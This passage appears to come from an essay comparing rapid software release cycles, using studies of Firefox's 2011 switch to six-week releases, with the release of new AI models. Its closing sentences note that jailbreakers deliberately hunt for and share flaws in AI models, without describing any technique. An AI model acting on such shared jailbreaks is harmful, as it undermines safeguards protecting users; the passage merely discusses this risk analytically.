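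Ordinary software offers a cleaner before-and-after comparison. In 2011 the Firefox web browser switched from releases about a year or more apart to one every six weeks. In a 2012 study, *Do Faster Releases Improve Software Quality?*, Khomh and colleagues compared versions from before and after the switch. They found that users didn't experience significantly more bugs after release and developers fixed bugs faster, but the program crashed sooner after people started using it. In a 2015 study of Firefox's test records, Mäntylä and colleagues found that testing had become narrower and concentrated on the riskiest features and regressions. These results suggest that a shorter cycle needn't mean worse software, but the comparison with AI models is limited. Each rapid release of Firefox contained fewer changes, and early users tried it in test versions first, whereas a new AI model can behave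 differently everywhere at once. Most crashes also happen by accident, while jailbreakers search for flaws on purpose and can share them, so a weakness that ordinary users would almost never encounter can still matter.
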